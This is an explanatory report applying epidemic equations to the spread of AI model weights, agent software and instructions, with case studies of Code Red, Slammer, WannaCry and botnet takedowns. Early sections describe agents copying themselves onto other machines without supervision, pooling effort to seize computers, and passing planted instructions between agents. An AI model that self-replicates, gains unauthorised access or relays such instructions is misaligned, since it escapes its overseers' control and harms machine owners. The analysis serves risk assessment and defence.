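# Epidemic models of the spread of AI model weights and agent software

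## Epidemic models and what counts as a copy of an AI system

Epidemic models are equations that describe how something passes from host to host through a population. Epidemiologists developed them for infectious disease in the early twentieth century, and other fields have since adopted them. *Application of SIR epidemiological model* (Rodrigues, 2016) lists uses for computer viruses, file sharing, rumours and the spread of applause through an audience. AI systems are an obvious next candidate because they are software that people, and now some programs, can copy at almost no cost. The equations may describe how that copying happens or only produce a curve of about the right shape, depending on what the copy is, where it is stored or run, and who or what makes the next one.

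### Four things that spread

A trained AI model is, in practice, one large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), while others keep them on their own servers and occasionally lose control of them. A model by itself only turns input into output. To make it act, developers wrap it in an agent scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop for taking one step after another. The model and scaffold together make an agent. People copy weights and scaffolds like any other files, and they also modify them. Someone who trains existing weights further produces a fine-tune, and someone who takes a scaffold's source code and develops it separately produces a fork.

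A running agent can also do the copying by setting up another agent on a different machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only when an agent deploys a working replica of its weights, its code and the environment they run in, without human supervision. Instructions can spread without any weights or programs moving. An agent reads text in a message or shared document, and the text leads it to write the same thing where other agents will read it.

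| What spreads | Host | Who makes the next copy | What ends a copy's spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A machine or account that stores the file | A person who downloads or re-uploads it | Deletion, or the loss of the download link |
| Agent scaffold | A machine or account that holds the program | A person who installs or forks it | Deletion, or replacement by another program |
| Self-copying agent | A machine or account on which the agent runs | The agent | Shutdown, or loss of access to the machine |
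| Instructions | An agent that has read them and acts on them | The agent that read them | Filtering, or clearing the agent's memory |

Definitions differ on which events count as a copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts only active systems that can help to add more of their kind. Moving weights onto a new disk therefore adds nothing to the count until somebody or something runs them, and a controlling agent with a dozen subagents counts once if they act as one system. An AI system that was already running counts as a new member if it joins in, even though nobody copied anything. A thousand downloads that nobody runs add a thousand copies of the weights but no agents, so we could infer little about the agents' reproduction number from the file's.

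The definition of "infected" can depend on a threshold the modeller chooses. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which applies epidemic equations to AI-generated text in training data, counts a model as infected once such text exceeds a chosen share of its training data. Fine-tunes require a similar choice, because someone has to decide how much a model can differ from its parent and still count as a copy.

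### The SIR model

The standard epidemic model sorts hosts into three groups. Susceptible hosts could receive a working copy and do not yet have one. Infected hosts have a copy and can pass it on. Removed hosts no longer can, because of cleaning, patching, deletion or shutdown. Write S for the susceptible share of all hosts and I for the infected share. Then

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

and the removed share grows at the rate γI. Here β is the number of transmissions per day that one infected host would cause if every host it reached were susceptible. Only a share S of them are, hence βS per infected host. The removal rate γ is the fraction of infected hosts that drop out per day, so a host stays infectious for 1/γ days on average.

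Put one infected host among hosts that are all susceptible. It causes β transmissions a day for 1/γ days, and the product is the basic reproduction number:

R0 = β/γ

Rodrigues gives the example of influenza in a British boarding school with 763 boys, where the best fit was β = 1.66 per day and an infectious period of 2.2 days, so R0 was about 3.65. Dodds (2017), in *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion*, sums a series to show that the same ratio holds when time moves in steps. If an infected host each day has a 20% chance of infecting another and a 10% chance of being removed, the expected number of hosts it infects is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + ... = 0.2/0.1 = 2.

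**The threshold.** The second equation can be written as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, so infections grow only while βS exceeds γ, which means R0 × S exceeds 1. That product is the current reproduction number R, the average number of new copies each copy makes at that point in the outbreak. It starts at R0 and falls as susceptible hosts run out.

**The doubling time.** Early on, S is close to 1, so infections grow like e^((β−γ)t) and double every ln 2/(β − γ) days, which is about 14 hours for the boarding school. It is more useful to write the doubling time in terms of the generation interval, the time from when a host receives a copy to when it passes one on. The average generation interval in this model is 1/γ, and the doubling time is that average times ln 2/(R0 − 1). R0 alone therefore doesn't determine how fast infections spread. At R0 = 2, infections double in about a week if the average generation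 interval is ten days, and in about 42 minutes if it is one hour.

If a fraction v of hosts cannot receive a copy, R starts at R0(1 − v). *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* sets this below 1, which gives v > 1 − 1/R0. At R0 = 2, more than half the hosts must be protected.

**The final size.** Now suppose nobody protects anything. Let x be the share of hosts that ever become infected. Each of them causes R0 transmissions on average, counting those that land on hosts already infected, so a typical host receives xR0 transmissions over the whole outbreak. If these arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is e^(−xR0), and the hosts that receive none are precisely the ones that escape:

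1 − x = e^(−xR0)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* makes this argument, and *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives the same equation by integrating the SIR system. At R0 = 2 the solution is x ≈ 0.80, meaning that the outbreak reaches about 80% of hosts if none are protected beforehand. It never starts if half of them are.

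The number of infected hosts stops growing once 50% of hosts have had the infection, because R has then fallen to 1. But by the formula for the peak in Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, about 15% of all hosts are infected at that moment. They go on infecting others, fewer than one each on average, until transmission ends. This overshoot adds another 30 points, bringing the total to 80%.

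Gog and Hollingsworth also work out what happens when a control measure begins partway through an outbreak, as it usually does when someone is trying to stop a leak or a worm. If R0 is 2, a lasting measure that cuts transmission by 60% lowers it to 0.8. By their formula, if the measure starts when 1% of hosts have been infected, the outbreak ends with about 3% having been infected, compared with about 43% if it starts at 30%.

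All of this assumes, as Gog and Hollingsworth set out, that hosts mix at random, become infectious at once, stay infectious for an exponentially distributed period, and are removed permanently. Permanent removal is probably the weakest of these assumptions for software. A patched server stays immune to attacks through the hole that was patched, but a person who deletes a file can download it again. For this reason, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* recommends the SIRS variant, in which removed hosts become susceptible again. An infection with R0 above 1 can then circulate indefinitely, and the final-size formula no longer applies.

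### Chance and unevenness

The SIR equations treat the number of infected hosts as a continuous quantity, which is fine for thousands of infections but badly wrong for the first few. A branching process models the start of an outbreak. Each infected host infects a random number of others, called its "offspring", drawn from a distribution with mean R. Each of those hosts then infects others according to the same distribution, and so on.

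Let z be the probability that a line of infections starting from one host dies out. If that host has n offspring, its line dies out only if all of their lines do, which happens with probability zⁿ. So z equals the average of zⁿ over the offspring distribution. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* states the general result that the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution of this equation, and that extinction is certain when R0 is 1 or less.

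If offspring follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when every host is equally infectious and only luck differs, the equation is z = e^(−R(1−z)). At R = 2 that gives z ≈ 0.20. Real transmission is usually less even. Epidemiologists describe it with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second number, the dispersion k; the smaller k is, the more of the transmission comes from a few hosts. The equation becomes z = (1 + (R/k)(1 − z))^(−k). The results at R = 2 differ a great deal:

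| Offspring distribution, mean 2 | Hosts that infect nobody | One introduction dies out | Ten introductions all die out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson | 14% | 20% | about 1 in 8 million |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 33% | 50% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.2 | 62% | 81% | 12% |

The middle row follows the simple rule in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, where n introductions all fail with probability 1/R0ⁿ. The bottom row is the most relevant to software, where a few popular accounts or busy machines may cause most of the spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports this pattern among AI agents and gives measured values of R. With k = 0.2, four out of five introductions die out even though R is well above 1, so a single release that fails to spread is weak evidence that R is low.

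Differences in how many others each host infects matter much less once an outbreak is under way. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* points out that in a large, well-mixed population of equally susceptible hosts, the final size of an outbreak depends on the average number of infections each host causes, not on how those infections are distributed among hosts. When transmission is very uneven (k = 0.2), most introductions fail, but one that takes off at R0 = 2 still infects 80% of hosts.

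### Wide spread with R below 1

An R below 1 sounds like containment. It is containment of each chain, and there may be a great many chains. One introduced copy leads to R further copies on average, those lead to R², and the total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.8, each introduction leads to an average of five copies, counting the introduced one. A source that makes a million introductions therefore accounts for about five million copies, even though R is below the epidemic threshold of 1.

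Epidemiologists see this pattern in animal diseases that jump to people and then pass between them for a few steps. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, call the results stuttering chains and show that the best estimate of R is the share of all cases that came from an earlier case. Their data are monkeypox cases from 1980 to 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Field teams had judged whether each patient was infected by an animal or a person. Of 209 cases, 147 came from animals and 62 from people, so the estimate of R is 62/209, or 0.30.

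If the teams had recorded only the total of 209, nobody could have worked out R, because different splits between introductions and onward transmission give the same total. Reported monkeypox incidence later rose twenty-fold. Twenty times as many infections from animals could have caused that rise with R unchanged, as could an increase in R from 0.30 to about 0.97 with no change in infections from animals. The two causes call for very different responses. A download counter for an AI model has the same defect, because it records a total but not where each copy went next.

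Errors in tracing bias estimates of R in predictable directions. The 209 monkeypox cases fell into 125 clusters, and 19 of the clusters contained more than one patient infected by an animal. Treating every cluster as a single chain gives an R of 0.40, but it counts some infections from animals as infections from other people. An analyst would make the same mistake by assuming that one person in an office had passed a model to another when both had downloaded it from its publisher. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also find that estimates of R are too high when observers miss many small chains but follow the large ones closely, and that estimates stay reasonably accurate when observers see at least 80% of cases. That level would be hard to reach for files on private disks.

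A low R can also mislead when agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of agents that try to gain access to computers and start more agents there. They define R as the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, divided by the fraction of agents lost in the same period. R does not depend on population size if the agents work alone, but if they pool their work, larger groups succeed more often and R rises. In one worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to break even, so R is 0.5 and the population shrinks. Above roughly 463 agents, R passes 1 and the population grows, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

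The figures in that example are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population of agents is near such a threshold. They also hold the loss rate fixed, though a large population may well be easier to detect. Still, the example is evidence against treating R as a fixed property of a piece of software that one small test can measure. Dodds objects more broadly that R0 combines the disease and the population's habits of contact in one figure and so becomes "a deceptive measure".

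### The rival account: adoption without contagion

Plenty of things spread along an S-shaped curve and are not infections. The usual model for new products comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who set it out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales histories for eleven kinds of durable goods. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

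dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who do not yet have the product. They adopt at a rate p independently of earlier adopters, for example because of advertising or their own search for a tool, plus a rate qF that rises with the share who already have the product. Bass called these two parts innovation and imitation. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 per year, adoption peaks after nine years, when nearly half of the eventual adopters have the product.

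When p is zero, the Bass model reduces to dF/dt = qF(1 − F), which is the SIR model with no removal. When q is zero, everyone comes to the product independently, and adoption grows fastest on the first day. The Bass model has no threshold. Nobody ever leaves the adopted group, so if p is above zero, everyone in the market eventually adopts, however low q is.

Fitting this equation to a download curve and finding a large q does not show that the software spread from user to user. One reason is that q measures imitation in the decision to download, not where the file came from. Someone may download a model because three colleagues use it and still get it from the publisher's page. If that page were deleted, this spread would stop, whatever the value of q. The spread is therefore source-driven, and R for the file may be close to zero throughout.

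A large q need not even mean imitation. Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, showed that the Bass curve also arises from people who merely differ in how inclined they are to buy. The algebra is short. Suppose nobody influences anybody, and a person has adopted by time t with probability

(1 − e^(−bt)) × exp(−h·e^(−bt))

where h stands for that person's reluctance. Let h vary across people, following an exponential distribution with mean a. Averaging over everyone gives

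F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

which is exactly the solution of Bass's equation with b = p + q and a = q/p. The product above with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 could equally be one with no imitation whatever and an average reluctance of 40. The two curves coincide at every point, so no amount of extra sales data would separate them.

The fitted q can also change as data are added. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, found that when buyers are more varied than the Bass model implies, the fitted q rises and the fitted p falls as the analyst adds later data points. The reverse happens when buyers are less varied. An analyst who refits the model each month could therefore mistake a rising q for strengthening word of mouth, when only the length of the data series has changed.

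### Four questions for every case

Since the curve alone cannot settle the matter, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Four questions go most of the way.

1. Does each copy come from an earlier copy? Code Red, the 2001 computer worm that epidemic equations fit best, passed from one infected server to the next. Where most copies come from one central source, R is low, and the rate of introductions matters more than anything the copies do afterwards.
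2. Can anyone count the susceptible hosts? Without that count, 80% of hosts is 80% of an unknown number, and nobody can tell whether a slowdown means that hosts have run out or that interest has faded.
3. Do copies get removed, and how fast? R0 is β divided by γ. If nothing removes copies, γ is zero, R0 has no finite value and the threshold disappears. Weights on a disconnected hard drive may sit there for years, neither spreading nor gone.
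4. Does an epidemic model predict better than an adoption curve? A close fit to the whole history is cheap, because both kinds of model can produce one. A fairer test fits each to the early data and compares their forecasts for the rest, or compares what each implies about an intervention, such as the removal of the original source, with what happened when somebody tried it.

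## Internet worms: Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry

Researchers first applied epidemic equations to software to study the computer viruses of the 1980s and early 1990s, which spread when people shared floppy disks. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled such viruses with a birth rate, the chance per day that an infected machine infects another, and a death rate, the chance per day that somebody finds the infection and removes it. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reviews that work. R0 is the birth rate divided by the death rate, and the threshold is again 1. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again, so a virus that takes hold above the threshold spreads until new infections balance clean-ups. In one of their simulations, with 100 machines and a birth rate five times the death rate, that balance occurs when 1 − 1/5 of the machines, or 80, are infected.

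IBM could compare the model with six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had ever turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. Those above it still took months or years to become common. People swapped disks mostly with the same few colleagues, so a virus kept reaching machines that already had it, and its growth could be closer to linear than exponential.

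Case counts also depend on how many people are checking for infections. In early 1992, news stories predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe huge numbers of hard disks on 6 March. In the two weeks before that date, reports of viruses of every kind rose to unprecedented levels because people were checking their machines. They found an older virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

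### Code Red

A worm finds vulnerable machines over a network and copies itself onto them, so it can spread without anyone carrying a disk. Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared in mid-July with a faulty random number generator, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. A new version with the fault fixed began spreading rapidly at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July.

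Each server infected with Code Red now picked internet addresses at random, out of about 4.3 billion, and tried to infect whatever was there. Any infected server was therefore as likely to hit one vulnerable server as another, so the random mixing assumed in simple epidemic models described the worm closely. Random mixing is a crude approximation for people, who meet their families more often than strangers.

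Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, posted a model of the outbreak to a mailing list that same night. In the post, Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, called it "late night, hasty math". The published version, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, is

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected and K is the number of servers that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. This is the SIR model with no removal. It assumes a fixed number of vulnerable servers, the same K for every machine, and no patching while the worm spreads. Its solution is

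a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T)))

where T is the time at which half the servers are infected. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of the worm's probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, each hour. They preferred probes to a count of the machines sending them, because an infected machine may scan for some time before it happens to reach any particular site, and the count lags as a result. The best fit was K = 1.8 per hour.

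At that rate, early infections double every ln 2/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. The ratio of infected to uninfected servers, a/(1 − a), grows in proportion to e^(Kt) throughout the model outbreak. If one server in 360,000 is infected at the start, the ratio takes ln(359,999)/1.8 = 7.1 hours to rise from 1/359,999 to 1, when half the servers are infected. The fitted curve reaches this halfway point at 16:54 UTC, just under seven hours after the outbreak began.

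*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, measured the spread separately. They monitored a block of mostly unused addresses covering 1/256 of the internet, where almost any incoming probe was suspicious. They counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to unused addresses. They found 359,104 infected hosts in under 14 hours, with exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. New infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute. The maximum slope of Staniford's curve is KN/4, where N is the number of vulnerable servers, which gives 2,700 a minute for 360,000 servers. The difference may not mean much, because one of the monitors lost its data at about the time of the peak.

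A date limit in the worm's code stopped it from spreading at midnight UTC. Machines with wrong clocks continued to spread it until the limit lapsed on 1 August, when it broke out again. The fitted K for this outbreak was about 0.7. Because K is proportional to the number of vulnerable servers, Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly less than 40% of the originally vulnerable servers were still vulnerable and that owners had fixed the rest.

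Direct measurements don't support this. Moore and colleagues probed ten thousand of the originally infected hosts every day and found that only 32% were patched when the second outbreak began. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of the July total. K must have fallen partly for some other reason, perhaps because network operators had started to filter the worm's traffic. Estimating the number of susceptible hosts from a growth rate, as Staniford and colleagues did here, can evidently give a result that is wrong by nearly a factor of two.

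Counting addresses is also an unreliable way to count infected machines. Between 2 and 16 August, infected machines sent out the worm from two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected machine could appear in the total many times. Other machines shared a single address and were undercounted.

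### Patching and congestion

The simple equation has a second problem, which shows up late on 19 July. With no removal, the number of active copies can only rise or level off. In fact the worm's probes declined for several hours before midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explain the decline with two changes to the model. People patch or disconnect machines, including machines the worm has not yet reached, and the worm's own traffic overloads routers and slows every copy down. In their two-factor model, S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious hosts, J is the number ever infected, R is the number removed after infection and Q is the number that owners protect before the worm arrives:

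dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μSJ

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

In the third equation, protection also spreads like an infection, and the remaining owners act faster the more machines the worm has hit. The fourth equation slows the worm as congestion grows. Zou and colleagues set η = 3, so when a third of all hosts are infectious, each copy spreads at (2/3)³, or about 30%, of its original rate. Their other values give an R0 of 16 at the start, but the number of infectious hosts still peaks and then falls because patching and congestion together bring the current R below 1.

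The two models give different estimates of how far the worm spread. Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had found most of the servers it would ever find by about 19:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues estimated that it had reached roughly 60% of susceptible online servers by then. The decline in probes is strong evidence against a model without removal, but it does not establish the 60% figure. Nobody had counted the vulnerable servers that escaped infection, so Zou and colleagues assumed a population of one million hosts and chose the other parameters to fit the data, as they acknowledge.

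It is also unclear how much human action contributed to the decline. Zou and colleagues point out that more than 150,000 infected hosts had become inactive before the worm was programmed to stop. Moore and colleagues, who collected those data, found that most of the hosts that became inactive did so in the last hour before midnight, and they attributed the large rise in inactive hosts to the worm's date limit.

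### Slammer

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that more than 90% of vulnerable hosts were infected within ten minutes. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines.

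Like Code Red, Slammer chose addresses at random. Code Red had to open a connection to each address, and it spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*).

For worms that scan at random, the early growth rate follows from two numbers. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, give it as

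β = rN/2³²

where r is the number of probes an infected host sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable hosts and 2³² is the number of addresses. This β is the K of Staniford's equation. Both worms allow a check of the formula against the fitted value:

| | Code Red | Slammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes per infected host, early on | about 11 per second | about 4,000 per second |
| Infected hosts counted | 359,000 | 75,000 |
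| K from the formula | 3.3 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| K fitted to the growth | 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |

The formula is accurate to within a factor of two for each worm, although their speeds differ by a factor of about a hundred. That is impressive for a calculation with no fitted parameters, but N in the table comes from counting infected hosts after the outbreak, and a forecaster would have to estimate it in advance.

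Slammer's published figures are slightly inconsistent. A K of 7 per minute gives a doubling time of ln 2/7 minutes, or 6 seconds. The reported 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the average time one infected host takes to infect another. The same researchers give a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, compared with the 23 minutes calculated above, probably for a similar reason. Either Slammer doubled every 6 seconds or its K was nearer 5 per minute. The difference hardly matters for defence, since both rates left defenders no time to act.

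The logistic curve fitted Slammer's early spread extremely well, but then the total probe rate abruptly levelled off. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending a total of 55 million probes per second, and networks could carry no more. Spread over 75,000 hosts, that is at most about 730 probes per second each, less than a fifth of the early rate. This was congestion of the kind in the two-factor model. It came too late to save many machines, because 55 million random probes per second still cover most of the internet's addresses in ten minutes. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues conclude that this relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections.

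### How fast and how complete a defence must be

*Internet Quarantine* used simulations to find out what kind of defence would have worked against a worm resembling Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 probes per second. A defence counted as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of those hosts after 24 hours. The results are the 95th percentile of at least 100 runs, because a few early infections make a large difference. Four hours into an undefended outbreak, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable hosts on average and 80% at the 95th percentile.

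If every machine on the internet takes part in the defence, one option is to blacklist each infected machine's address a fixed time after its infection. This worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes and failed quickly beyond that. The limit follows from the SIR threshold, R0 = 1. A blacklisted host can no longer infect anyone, so the reaction time acts as the infectious period, and R0 is β multiplied by it. For this worm β is 3 per hour, so R0 passes 1 at 20 minutes.

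The other option is to filter traffic by its content. One signature identifies every copy of the worm, so the reaction time is counted only once, from the first infection, after which all spread stops. With this method, the defenders had two hours to react. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes per second, they would have two minutes. Only the product of the probe rate r and the number of hosts N matters, so Slammer was equivalent to a worm sending about 830 probes per second at 360,000 hosts, and the limit for stopping it was also a little over two minutes.

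Partial coverage was a harder problem than slow reaction. Moore and colleagues mapped the hosts that Code Red had infected onto the networks that make up the internet, then simulated an outbreak in which defenders took two hours to react. When 75% of these networks filtered traffic at the edge of their customers' networks, the worm still reached more than 25% of hosts within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. But when the worm sent 100 probes per second, even filters at the top 100 providers could not hold it below 18%, however quickly they reacted. These filters missed about 1% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. Infected machines were never cleaned in the simulation, so there was no threshold below which the worm would die out, and it kept spreading along the unfiltered paths.

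### Networks with hubs

Code Red could reach any IP address directly, whereas an email virus reaches only the people in its victim's address book, and some address books are very large. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that when the number of contacts varies enough across a network, the epidemic threshold vanishes, so even a virus with a very low transmission rate can keep spreading.

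Suppose that an infected host transmits along each of its links at rate β and recovers at rate γ. Follow a randomly chosen link to the host at its end. A host with 400 links is a hundred times as likely to be there as a host with 4, and once infected it can pass the infection to a hundred times as many others. The average number of links, counted this way, is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number. The infection can persist if

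(β/γ) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1

In a network where 99% of hosts have 4 links and 1% have 400, the mean is about 8 links, but ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is about 203, so β/γ needs to exceed only about 0.005 for a worm to spread. If every host had 8 links, β/γ would need to exceed 0.125. If the share of hosts with k links instead falls off as a power of k, with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold tends to zero.

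The result holds strictly only for an infinite network in which links join hosts at random and a hub can spread the infection over each of its many links as readily as an ordinary host can over each of its few. Any finite network has some threshold, though it may be very low. The model also assumes that a recovered host can catch the infection again, which does not suit patched servers. Alun Lloyd, who studied the same problem with Robert May, objected to this assumption, according to eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. Immunity alone would not restore the threshold in the infinite network, but hubs tend to catch an infection early, and once they are immune the infection spreads much less easily through the rest of the network.

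eWeek also summarises the finding as meaning that a virus will spread widely even at very low levels of infection, which overstates it. With no threshold, a weakly transmitted virus can persist, but only in a tiny share of hosts. Hubs are also an opportunity for defenders. In the example, protecting the 1% of hosts with 400 links leaves nobody with more than 4, and the threshold rises to at least 0.25. Protecting a random 1% changes almost nothing.

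### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed it in the code and registered it. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe this as an accidental kill switch and say it halted the attack after seven hours.

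In the SIR model, patching removes hosts one at a time, while registering WannaCry's kill-switch domain cut the transmission rate β to almost zero for every copy that could reach it. No estimate of R from the first seven hours would have predicted this drop. All copies depended on that domain, and someone had to read the code to find this weakness. Agent software whose copies all call one company's model over the internet has a similar dependency.

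The kill switch did not decrypt any files, and it could not stop copies on networks that blocked access to the address. An attacker could also release a version without the check. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, another destructive worm of 2017, about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of these attacks, with modest changes to the code, could have caused around $100 billion.

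### The supply of exploits

All the models so far assume a working worm. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ask how often someone will have one. They consider AI that helps people write worms, not worms that carry a language model. They argue that the bottleneck is the "elite exploit", a way to break into widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control of the machine. An attacker needs such an exploit to have a worm to release, and a worm that uses one will usually have an R0 far above 1. The number of outbreaks therefore depends mainly on how many people can obtain an exploit and want to use it.

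Halstead and Righetti's best evidence that attackers mainly lacked elite exploits comes from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. The other skills needed for a worm were evidently already common enough. Halstead and Righetti also note that individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder, so there was no shortage of people willing to do it.

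The risk estimate drew on a pilot survey and a model that combines attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage. The survey covered cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", forecasters with strong records, and had 17 to 21 respondents per wave between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents considered a baseline with no further AI progress and a scenario in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, that scenario assumed open weights and no safeguards.

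In the risk model, that scenario adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The median respondent's probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti stress that these are order-of-magnitude figures. The respondents had read a draft of the report before answering, which weakens the support their broad agreement gives it.

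The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much better than earlier ones at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. When they wrote, they did not think the scenario had arrived, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of that level would bring it about.

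The survey also asked about giving vetted defenders unrestricted access to a model four months before its weights became public. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and some argued that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

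The older worms give some support to those who doubt the value of a head start for defenders. Code Red struck 23 days after Microsoft released the patch. Slammer struck about six months after its patch, and at least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable. A head start gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, but it protects only the machines whose owners install the fixes before the worm arrives.

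## Botnet takedowns: Conficker, Emotet and Mirai

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes a botnet as a network of infected computers that someone continues to control, usually without the owners' knowledge. Its operators can tell every machine at once to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install another program, whereas nobody controlled Code Red or Slammer after their release.

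An infected machine has to contact its operators to get instructions, usually through command-and-control servers. The malware Emotet carried a list of dozens of server addresses and tried each in turn about every fifteen minutes, according to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Those servers were mostly hacked websites, which passed messages on to two further layers of servers that the operators rented. Machines infected with Conficker, an older worm, all calculated the same 250 new web addresses each day instead of using a fixed list. The operators needed to register only one of those addresses to reach the whole botnet, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

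Defenders can cut off the operators' control of a botnet or clean the infected machines. To cut off control, they seize the command servers or redirect their addresses to a "sinkhole", a server of the defenders' own that logs each connection and forwards nothing. The machines stay infected until someone removes the malware from each one, which usually depends on a very large number of owners.

### What a takedown changes in the model

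Let I be the number of infected machines and S the susceptible share, as before, and add a term to the SIR equation for infections that come from outside the botnet:

dI/dt = βSI − γI + m

Here m is the number of machines infected per day by sources outside the botnet, such as a different botnet or a factory. Cleaning raises γ, patching lowers S, and cutting control can lower β, depending on how the malware spreads. None of these actions changes m. Conficker's machines found new victims without the operators' direction, so a sinkhole did not change β. Emotet's machines sent spam under the operators' direction, so losing the servers should have brought β close to zero.

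If R = βS/γ stays below 1 and m is steady, infections settle at the level where gains equal losses:

I = (m/γ) / (1 − R)

Suppose another botnet installs 1,000 copies a day, each copy lasts ten days on average, and R is 0.8. About 50,000 machines are then infected at any time. If the police clean all of them in one day and change nothing else, the number climbs back to about 25,000 in five weeks.

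### Conficker: six years of cleaning up

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch. By then a second version was also spreading on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords.

Late that month Microsoft, internet registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block each day's addresses before the operators could use them. The group made two mistakes in March, which let the operators move part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. The group still kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet, and the operators eventually abandoned it.

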